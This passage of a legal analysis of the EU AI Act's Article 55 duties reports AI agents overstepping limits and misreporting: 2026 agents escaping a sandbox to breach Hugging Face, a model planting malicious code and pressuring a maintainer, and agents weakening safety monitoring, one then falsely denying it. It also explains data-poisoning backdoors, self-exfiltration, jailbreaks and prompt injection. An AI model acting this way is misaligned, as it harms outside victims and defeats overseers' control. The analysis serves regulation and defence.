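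The intrusion could still reveal a problem under Article 55 if the business systems offered a route to the weights. An intruder in an IT system might reset an engineer's password or find a key that someone had pasted into a chat. Cathedral's failure to break in directly is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out such a route. A regulator would want to know which accounts the intruders could have taken over and which systems those accounts could reach. If one of those systems controls access to the weights, securing the sales software is part of protecting the model.

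The Code's controls apply more widely than that. Appendix 4.1 aims to prevent unauthorised network access in general, whether or not the system accessed leads to the weights. Appendix 4.5 calls for bug bounties, intrusion detection and a team that responds to alerts. If Anthropic's account is right, several of these controls worked, but only after outsiders had read internal messages.

### Poisoned training data

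An intruder who could write to the weight store, not just read from it, could alter the model that all the provider's customers use. An attacker can also alter a model without breaking into anything, by planting material in its training text. This is called data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so standard tests can easily miss the backdoor.

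*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, as researchers had generally assumed. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

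With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, while 100 weren't enough. The larger models saw far more clean text, but this didn't dilute the effect:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

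Earlier work had assumed that a percentage of the training data was poisoned, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or in an afternoon with a chatbot.

The researchers also tested a more dangerous backdoor than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German.

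The largest of the 72 models took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly a five-hundredth of the Act's threshold. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would also be enough for a frontier model, which goes through much more training afterwards, but the trend gives providers no reason to assume that a model's size will protect it.

### Who tampered, and how?

Suppose a contractor who prepares safety-training data secretly adds a few hundred examples that teach the model to provide pathogen protocols when given a secret phrase, and then sells the phrase. A buyer would get the same protocol as someone who used a role-play prompt. But the role-play exploits a weakness that the provider's training left behind, whereas the contractor created a new one by corrupting the model. The contractor's act is a breach of integrity and belongs under cybersecurity, even if the role-play doesn't.

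A stranger who posts poisoned pages on his own website is harder to classify, because the provider's own software collects them. He has no access to the provider's systems and hasn't changed anything that belongs to the provider. But he has deliberately altered how the finished model works, and Article 15(5) already treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity matter for high-risk systems. The better view is that Article 55 covers this too. It shouldn't cover every attempt to influence a model, though. A company that fills the web with praise for its own vacuum cleaners may worsen the model's shopping advice, but this is a problem of data quality, like ordinary spam.

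Sabotage can also target the training process. A disgruntled engineer might change a setting so that a training run costing millions fails, or delete the saved versions of the model needed to restart it. Usually this harms only the provider. Sabotage is more serious if the engineer weakens the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, because the provider may then release a dangerous model without knowing it.

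### Does the article require more than Commitment 6?

Under Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, in nearly the same words as Article 55, but only against risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. Tampering isn't on that list. An intruder who rewrites the weights is still covered, because he has gained unauthorised access. But the commitment doesn't clearly cover an outsider who poisons the training data through a website, or an employee who misuses access he is supposed to have.

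Appendix 4.4 partly addresses tampering. One of its aims is to reduce the risk of sabotage "to model training and use", and the measure it lists is checking training data for signs of tampering. It also calls for background checks on people with "read or write access" to unpublished weights. Write access matters mainly for tampering, since a thief needs only read access. But these measures are listed under insider threats, and a stranger who plants pages in the training data is not an insider, although checking the data might still catch those pages.

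The same check is hard to assign to one duty because it appears in two other places in the Code. Measure 3.1 mentions reviewing training data for poisoning as a way to gather information about systemic risks, and Measure 5.1 lists filtering and cleaning training data as a safety mitigation. A provider could do the work once and count it towards both the risk-mitigation and cybersecurity duties.

Checking training data won't reveal a change that someone makes after training. An engineer could edit the finished weights, or replace the file on the servers with an altered version. Appendix 4 doesn't list a direct check against this, although confidential computing can help to prove which software is running. As a simple check, the provider can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and compare it with the fingerprint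 of the file on each server. The provider could also require a second person to approve changes to the weights or the training code.

Article 55 probably requires precautions against tampering, even where Commitment 6 doesn't. Protecting a model naturally includes protecting it from corruption, and Recital 115 mentions securing algorithms and data sets as well as weights. Tampering can also be a systemic risk in its own right, because a backdoor planted in the official version reaches all the provider's customers at once, whereas a thief has to find computers and users for a stolen model.

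The duty can't require certainty, however. A fingerprint doesn't detect a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the approved file already contains it. Poisoned documents are also hard to find. If the clean documents in the largest experiment had been as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in every 620,000 would have been poisoned. Automatic filters could easily find pages of random tokens, but a careful attacker would write pages that look normal.

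## When the model itself breaks out or steals its weights

In ordinary security work, an insider threat is a person who misuses access that an organisation has given them. The Code extends the term to AI models. Companies now let agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, carry out long tasks on their own. An agent that maintains a company's software may have passwords and permission to move files, so it can do much of the damage that a dishonest engineer could.

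The Code similarly broadens the idea of theft. Its definition of "(self-)exfiltration" covers the removal of a model's weights from secure storage "by the model itself".

A model can't steal its own weights just by answering questions. A server combines the user's text with the weights and sends back more text, which doesn't let the model open the file that holds the weights. Self-exfiltration is possible only if the model has tools on a machine that can reach the file and send large amounts of data outside. The Code's main safeguard against this is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists sandboxes among the Code's four requirements for dealing with insiders.

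It helps to separate three events:

- Self-exfiltration: a model copies its weights to a place that the provider doesn't control.
- Breakout: a model gets out of its test environment and attacks someone else's systems, but its weights stay where they were.
- Weakened monitoring: a model switches off or loosens the checks that the provider runs on it.

The same security control can protect a model from thieves and protect people from the model. Article 55(1)(d) requires protection for the model, so it matters which of these purposes a control is serving.

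### A model that takes its weights out

Suppose a provider lets an agent manage its backups and tells it never to lose a file. When the provider's storage fills up, the agent copies the weights to a rented server abroad. Staff at the hosting company can now read them, and the provider may not know that the copy exists.

The cybersecurity duty applies when an agent makes an unauthorised copy of a model's weights, because the weights are then no longer confidential. Under EU law, a cyber threat needs neither a human attacker nor a hostile aim, so it makes little difference whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or deliberately evaded control. If a human engineer had made the same copy, it would have been either a leak or a theft, and Recital 115 lists both.

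If the agent copied a different model's weights, this would be exfiltration because the agent would be an unauthorised actor, but it would not literally be self-exfiltration.

The risk-mitigation duty also applies, because the provider may lose control of the model, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct it, change it or shut it down. This would happen, for example, if a copy were running on a server the provider can't reach. Self-exfiltration is the easy case for Article 55, since keeping the weights on the provider's systems protects both the model and everyone else. Reportedly, none of the 2026 incidents below involved a model exfiltrating its own weights.

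### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, and on a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

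OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

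An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face's servers are not part of OpenAI's model or its physical infrastructure. Keeping the agents away from those servers means protecting others from the model, which falls under the risk-mitigation duty in point (b). Point (a) is also relevant because it requires adversarial testing. OpenAI had good reason to test for dangerous hacking skills, but a test that itself creates a systemic risk can't sensibly fulfill a duty to look for such risks.

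The damage inside OpenAI is different because an intruder with administrator-level access to a provider's cloud has breached the provider's security in any ordinary sense. If that part of the cloud stored or ran a model on the EU market, or could be used to reach one, the cybersecurity duty covers the breach. It wouldn't matter that one of the intruding models was unreleased, because the provider has to protect its released model against other models it is testing as well as against hackers and employees.

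The internal part of the incident therefore matters more for Article 55(1)(d), although most public attention went to Hugging Face.

### Other attacks on outsiders

Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) called the Hugging Face breach the first documented case of an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June.

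In one of these earlier incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Medicare breach has no obvious connection with the cybersecurity duty, since the data belonged to Australians and the portal to the Australian government. Even the risk-mitigation duty applies less directly than it may seem, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. But the provider can't treat the breach as irrelevant to Europe, because an agent that can get into an Australian health portal might well get into a German one, and point (b) requires the provider to deal with risks before they materialise.

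In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the test in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm had resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so it didn't have to break out to reach the project.

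The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A secure sandbox would have protected the project's maintainer, but it would not have corrected the model's behaviour. That requires training, which the Code treats as a safety mitigation. Article 55 binds Anthropic rather than the institute, so the most natural question under the Act is whether Anthropic had assessed and reduced the risk of such behaviour, not whether the model's weights were secure.

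### Agents that weaken monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent had tried too hard to finish its task, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

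Whether an agent's disabling of monitoring is a cybersecurity matter depends on what the monitoring is for. If it raises an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, turning it off weakens the protection of the model, and the cybersecurity duty applies even if nobody steals anything afterwards. Other monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour by the agents themselves, such as attempts to attack outsiders. It mainly protects other people, so weakening it falls under risk mitigation. The Code supports this, since its examples of safety mitigations include defences against a model's ability to subvert other safety mitigations.

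OpenAI called the monitoring in its October cases safety monitoring, which suggests that it falls under point (b). In practice, though, the two duties are hard to separate because one tool can serve both. The secrets that the agents read before the Hugging Face breach included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. If a tool like that also monitors the systems that store weights, a provider has to protect it under both duties.

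Read literally, the phrase "circumvention of safety measures" in Recital 115 fits these cases. But the recital lists it among threats related to malicious use or attacks, and an agent that interprets a routine instruction too broadly is neither an obvious attacker nor a malicious user.

### Does the Act reach a model under test?

The European Commission has treated the summer's incidents as a test of its new powers. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern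 mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the Commission.

In August, the AI Office sent a first round of information requests to more than 30 providers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

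Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes pre-release research and testing, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, described this second exclusion as fatal in the present situation, because the duties in Chapter V apply only once a model is on the market.

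Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official believes the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a lab.

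The comparison doesn't fit the Act's wording very well. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplies a model that escapes. Article 2(8) contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't cover an accidental attack on another company.

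The official's theory also has a timing problem, because a sandbox has to be secure before the model escapes. If the Act doesn't apply until the escape, the provider had no duty under the Act to build a secure sandbox, and it is hard to see how the escape could prove a breach. The theory works better for duties that arise after the escape, such as limiting the damage and reporting it.

The Commission has better arguments. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential harm. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts once a provider learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training is finished. Point (b) also mentions risks from development. Together these suggest that the legislators wanted to address at least some of what happens before release. Still, a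 recital can't override Article 2(8), and a duty to assess how a released model was developed isn't the same as a duty to protect a model that may never be released.

The dispute matters less for the Hugging Face breach than the coverage suggests, because one of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a model is on the market. If Sol was already available in the EU, OpenAI owed all four duties for it, and later testing it without its filters wouldn't make it an unreleased model again. Cornelißen reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. The Commission would also have to show how much Sol contributed, since, according to Constantin, the unreleased model did most of the work in the breach.

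**Models for internal use.** A company might also finish a model and use it for years without selling access. Using it to run the company's accounts or write its software isn't testing or development of that model, so Article 2(8) is hard to apply. But the company would probably not be the model's provider, because it has not placed the model on the market. Recital 97 says the obligations should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the obligations might apply to some internal use. For example, running the systems that a public chatbot depends on isn't a purely internal use.

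The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes further than the Act clearly does. Signatories write their safety framework in light of the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. These commitments are evidence of good practice, but they can't extend the Act to models it excludes.

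How point (d) applies is least certain when the model to be protected is unreleased. If a company has one model on the market and a stronger one on an internal server, and the stronger one copies its own weights to the outside, the wording of the Act suggests that the company has not breached point (d). This is an awkward result, because the stronger model is also the more dangerous one to lose. The result would change if the escape also put the released model at risk.

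### Was it a serious incident?

Even if the Act applies, point (c) requires a provider to report only "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which requires an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. The system requirement is a minor obstacle, since an agent with tools is an AI system in the normal sense, but the harm requirement is harder to meet.

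Nobody died because of the Hugging Face breach, and a site for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. Running code on 41 servers might be serious harm to property, if property includes digital services and data. Exposing personal data could infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper calls many of the terms in the definition undefined or vague, so a provider can reasonably be unsure whether the breach meets it.

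In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) concluded that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) took a narrower view of what the Act requires.

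OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. This doesn't show that it accepted a duty to do so, and under the Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Independent researchers had revealed the incident and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it couldn't confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

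Reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Euractiv wrote that it hadn't, while Cornelißen wrote that the Commission had confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report rather narrowly. That is plausible, but agents leaving messages on a wiki falls well short of the harms in Article 3(49), so a narrow reading may also be correct.

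The definition of a serious incident works poorly for near misses. When OpenAI's team saw models reaching the internet in May, the escape alone probably didn't qualify because it had not yet led to a listed harm, even though a warning would have been most useful then. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring providers to reassess their safety frameworks after near misses that suggest the risks are unacceptable. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches also covers self-exfiltration.

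US state laws have a similar gap. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois require reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which must involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met this test, and argued that laws should require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

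### Should containment count as cybersecurity?

There is a good practical case for treating all containment as cybersecurity. The controls that stop a thief from moving through a network also stop an agent, and it would be strange for a provider to give the two jobs to separate teams. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, seems to agree. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she told the Scientific Panel in October that the information requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

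The general EU definition of cybersecurity offers some legal support, because it covers protecting both systems and other people affected by cyber threats, and Hugging Face was affected by one. This argument would be strong if Article 55 simply required "cybersecurity", but the article requires protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, which do not include Hugging Face.

The Code's support for the broad view is also limited. Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes as a security mitigation to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, and doesn't mention attacks on third parties. Calling a model an insider threat doesn't change what the security measures protect. A bank's controls on its staff exist mainly to stop them from stealing from the bank. If a cashier robbed the shop next door, few people would call it a failure of the bank's security.

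On the narrow view, point (b) still protects outsiders, but the Commission would have to show that the provider failed to deal with a systemic risk. Under point (d), it could ask more directly whether the security was adequate.

The best way to decide which points apply is to look at what the agent could reach. If a sandbox fails and the agent gets into systems that store, run or guard a released model, the failure falls under point (d), even if the only victim is another company. If the agent never had a route to any such system and attacked a hospital over the internet, the failure falls under point (b) alone.

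## Circumvention of safety measures

The agents in OpenAI's October cases loosened safeguards on their own initiative, but more often a person tries to get around them. Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity protection should duly consider, and it is the most disputable item in the list. If the phrase covers jailbreaks, then refusal training is a cybersecurity measure and each new jailbreak is a partial failure of the provider's cybersecurity. But it isn't obvious why the recital includes the phrase if jailbreaks are excluded.

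The Act doesn't define "safety measures". The phrase is more naturally read to include refusals and filters than to mean only the locks and access controls around the weights. Legislators used "technical safety measures" to mean refusals and filters in the 2026 amendments, and AI companies use the word "safety" in much the same way. A provider could still argue for the narrower reading, which would make the phrase uncontroversial. On the broader reading, the question is which ways of getting round refusals and filters count as circumvention.

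### Prompts, fine-tuning and a switched-off filter

The man with the role-play used nothing but text, and the safeguards simply weren't good enough to stop him.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and it can remove the model's refusals. The legal position depends heavily on whose copy is fine-tuned. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model has already breached the provider's security by stealing it. Someone who fine-tunes a published model had permission to download the weights. The hardest case is a customer who uploads examples to a provider's fine-tuning service to get a private version of the model. If the examples train that version to stop refusing, the customer has changed its weights, which sounds like a breach of integrity. But the service exists to change weights, and other customers' models stay the same.

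An intruder could also use an administrator's stolen password to log in to the provider's servers and switch off the filter that checks the model's answers for pathogen protocols. Every customer would then have a less protected model, even though the intruder never touched the weights. Nearly everyone would call this a cybersecurity failure.

The intruder's case raises a small textual problem, because a filter is often a separate program from the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) described classifiers that "sit around the model" and flag harmful conversations. Article 55 protects the model and its physical infrastructure, and such a classifier is, strictly speaking, neither. However, the recital supports treating the safeguards around a model as part of what the provider has to protect.

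### Three readings

On the wide reading, all of these events are cybersecurity failures. The argument has three premises:

1. Refusals and filters are part of how the model works, so protecting the model includes protecting them.
2. Recital 115 mentions circumvention without limiting how it happens.
3. Someone who defeats a safeguard with a clever prompt exploits a weakness on purpose, as a hacker does.

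If they are all true, the provider owes adequate protection against jailbreaks under point (d).

The narrow reading counts circumvention only when it involves unauthorised access:

1. Cybersecurity in EU law protects systems and data, and a message from a customer who is entitled to send messages normally compromises neither.
2. Everything else in the recital's list involves someone getting into the provider's systems or the provider losing control of the model, so circumvention should mean something similar.

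If circumventing a safety measure counts as a cybersecurity breach only when it involves unauthorised access, the rule covers an intruder who switches off a model's safety filter but not a user who gets past it with a role-play prompt. "Unauthorised access" would also have to include misuse of legitimate access, since otherwise the rule would not cover an employee who switches off the filter for a friend.

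On the divided reading, providers must consider circumvention when they design their security, but the model's resistance to jailbreaks belongs to the risk-mitigation duty:

1. Article 55(1)(d) protects the model, while a jailbreak typically endangers other people and leaves the model unchanged.
2. Point (b) already covers harm from the use of a model, including use by people who have talked it out of a refusal.
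3. A recital can guide how a provider carries out a duty without adding a new one.

Security design depends a good deal on how easily safeguards fail. Suppose a provider lets an internal AI agent maintain the servers that store the model's weights, and relies on the agent's training to make it refuse any request to copy them. An attacker could hide an instruction to copy the weights in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. A provider that has duly considered circumvention would remove the agent's access to the weights rather than rely on it to refuse.

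Providers need to protect their filters from theft too, because an outsider with a copy of a filter can test ways to get past it without the provider seeing the failed attempts. A model's refusals are unlikely to remain in place after its weights are stolen, so a provider can't use them to justify weaker protection for the weights.

The three readings disagree on fewer cases than one might expect:

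| Event | Wide reading: does (d) cover it? | Narrow reading | Divided reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying user gets a protocol through role-play | Yes | No | No, (b) does |
| A customer removes refusals through the provider's fine-tuning service | Yes | No | No, (b) does |
| A stranger removes refusals from a published model | Yes | No | No, (b) does |
| A thief removes refusals from a stolen copy | Yes | Yes, because of the theft | Yes, and the provider should have planned for it |
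| An intruder switches off a filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden instruction makes an internal agent copy the weights | Yes | Yes, because of the copying | Yes, and the provider should have planned for it |

The practical dispute is therefore about people who use only the access the provider gave them. The narrow and divided readings differ mainly in how much a provider must consider jailbreaks when designing its security.

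### What the wording supports

The recital refers to "unauthorised releases" and "unauthorised access", but doesn't qualify "circumvention" in the same way. This gives the wide reading some support, though not strong support, because it suggests that the legislators chose not to limit circumvention to unauthorised acts. Circumventing a safeguard already implies that its owner doesn't want it to happen, so they may have left the word out because "unauthorised circumvention" would be odd wording.

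If circumvention counts only when it involves unauthorised access, as the narrow reading holds, the phrase "circumvention of safety measures" adds very little, because the recital already lists unauthorised access. Supporters of this reading can answer that other items on the list overlap too, since stealing weights nearly always involves unauthorised access. They can also say the phrase makes clear that an intruder who switches off a filter is covered even without reaching the weights.

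The divided reading relies on the words "duly consider", but the same words apply to leaks, which nobody would leave to point (b). It is unclear why the phrase should be weaker for jailbreaks.

Whether Article 55 requires a model to resist role-play prompts has to be decided from the article's wording rather than the verb in Recital 115. A leak destroys the confidentiality of the weights, so "cybersecurity protection for the model" would cover it even without the recital. Few people would read those words alone as a duty to make a model resist role-play. The strongest remaining argument for that duty would be the analogy with Article 15(5), which treats hostile inputs to high-risk systems as a cybersecurity matter. The wide reading therefore depends mainly on the recital, while the coverage of accidental leakage and unauthorised releases does not.

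The *Nilsson* rule doesn't exclude reading Article 55 to cover jailbreaks, because that reading isn't clearly contrary to the article's wording. But a court would be deriving a substantial new obligation from half a line in the preamble that uses the verb "consider".

### Overlap with testing and risk mitigation

The wide reading does not make points (a) and (b) fully redundant, although critics could object that it does. Point (a) requires tests, and testing a safeguard is different from having a good one. Point (b) also covers many risks that don't involve circumvention, such as a model that manipulates its users without anyone asking it to.

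The wide reading would duplicate the part of (b) that deals with deliberate misuse. Providers train a model to refuse pathogen requests because some people will make them, and some of those people will keep trying after a refusal. If resisting those repeated attempts counts as cybersecurity, it is hard to say which measures against misuse would fall outside (d).

The Act allows duplication elsewhere, so duplication isn't a decisive objection here. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems, as broad enough to address many forms of adversarial use and manipulation. It adds that the Act's risk-management rules partly make up for gaps in that article, since they require providers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. A single attack on a medical system can therefore raise both a cybersecurity question and a risk-management question.

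A more awkward consequence of the wide reading is that a provider with no safeguards would face fewer legal problems than one with safeguards. If a provider trains its model to refuse pathogen requests and a jailbreak gets through, point (d) applies as well as point (b). If another provider never trained its model to refuse, there is no measure to circumvent, so only point (b) applies.

The word "mitigate" in point (b) already implies that the measures work, since a refusal that fails after one repeated request hardly mitigates anything. It would be coherent to read (b) as determining which safeguards a model needs and (d) as determining how strong they must be, but that division seems unnecessary if (b) already covers effectiveness.

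The technical literature hasn't settled the matter. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of benchmarks based on the Act, discusses the adversarial testing in point (a) under robustness and quotes point (d) separately. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) condenses Article 55(1) into a single duty to "establish cybersecurity and adversarially test" for systemic risks. Summaries like these help engineers organise their work but carry little weight as interpretations of the law.

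### Purpose, and the problem of published weights

The Act's purpose is still the best argument for the wide reading. A regulator with two legal bases is more likely to get a reluctant provider to act against misuse. But point (b) already serves this purpose, so the wide reading would have to add something useful to justify its drawbacks.

One drawback of treating the removal of a model's refusals as a cybersecurity failure is the effect on open-weight models. Davies reported that these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and a provider can't stop anyone from fine-tuning a downloaded copy. A provider that publishes weights would therefore lose much of its ability to comply with Article 55(1)(d), even though the Act doesn't ban publication.

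Point (b) deals with published models better than the cybersecurity duty does, because it allows the Commission to ask whether publishing the weights was an acceptable risk, given that the refusals probably wouldn't last. Supporters of reading the cybersecurity duty to cover circumvention could use the words "if appropriate" in Recital 115 to make an exception for published models. The duty would then be lightest for the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove, which is a strange result for a reading based on the purpose of preventing misuse.

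The divided reading is the best of the three. It gives the recital's phrase some practical effect, which the narrow reading barely does, without relying on a recital to create a duty. It also keeps jailbreaks of dangerous models firmly within the Act.

### How the Code divides the work

The Code has separate commitments for safety and security, so its drafters had to decide where jailbreaks belong. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a single measure had previously covered both safety and security before it was split in two.

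That second draft also had signatories adopt safety mitigations to fulfil point (b) alone, and security mitigations to fulfil points (b) and (d). This difference is the clearest evidence in the drafting history that the drafters saw refusals and filters as risk mitigation. They aimed the security commitment at people trying to obtain unreleased weights and "associated assets".

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the two commitments separate. It defined associated assets as information critical to training the model, such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code. That definition doesn't cover a filter that runs alongside the finished model.

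The safety measures in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included refusal training and filters, but didn't mention jailbreaks. The closest reference was an introductory recital on checking that mitigations are robust, which suggested, among other methods, paying members of the public to find "vulnerabilities in safety mitigations".

The final Code of July 2025 is more explicit:

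| Version | Legal basis for safety mitigations | Legal basis for security mitigations | What the security commitment covers | Jailbreaks in the safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Article 55(1)(b) | Article 55(1)(b) and (d) | Obtaining unreleased weights and associated assets | Not mentioned |
| Third draft | Articles 55(1) and 56(2)(d), Recital 114 | The same, plus Recital 115 | Unauthorised access to unreleased weights and associated assets | Not mentioned |
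| Final Code | Article 55(1), Recital 114 | Article 55(1), Recitals 114 and 115 | Unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft | Safety mitigations must withstand them sufficiently |

Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. The robustness required depends partly on how the provider releases the model. The measure falls under Commitment 5, which cites Recital 114 but not Recital 115, the one that mentions circumvention. Commitment 6 cites both recitals but doesn't include circumvention among the risks it covers.

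The omission of circumvention of safety measures looks deliberate because, between March and July 2025, the drafters widened the security commitment with other terms that also appear in Recital 115. But they also left out cyberattacks and put accidental leakage only in the glossary, so their choice of terms doesn't prove what they intended. In their notes on the split, they mention requests for more detail on safety mitigations and for more concrete mitigations generally, but they don't discuss the recital's reference to circumvention.

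Other parts of the Code follow the same division. Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", vulnerability to exfiltration, and poor infrastructure security as separate sources of systemic risk. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluators test the safety mitigations under attack. They consider whether anyone has circumvented them and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

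Measure 4.1 requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting both safety and security mitigations. If a serious incident occurs, the provider's report must include any circumvention that contributed to it.

This evidence fits the divided reading well and the narrow reading almost as well, but it doesn't quite exclude the wide reading. The final Code cites Article 55(1) as a whole for both commitments, so a supporter of the wide reading could argue that signatories fulfil part of point (d) through Commitment 5. That argument would have been much harder to make under the second draft.

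Appendix 4 of the Code also contains no control specifically for filters, a gap that matters on every reading. Its general network measures would help against the intruder with the stolen password, but its background checks and access lists concern the weights, so they don't cover an employee who can edit the filter's settings but can't reach the weights. A provider could close the gap by requiring a second person to approve changes to a filter and by setting an alert if a filter stops running. Article 55 probably requires such precautions even though the Code doesn't list them, because switching off a filter on the provider's servers is the clearest example of circumvention that is also a cybersecurity failure.

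### How well safeguards held in 2025 and 2026

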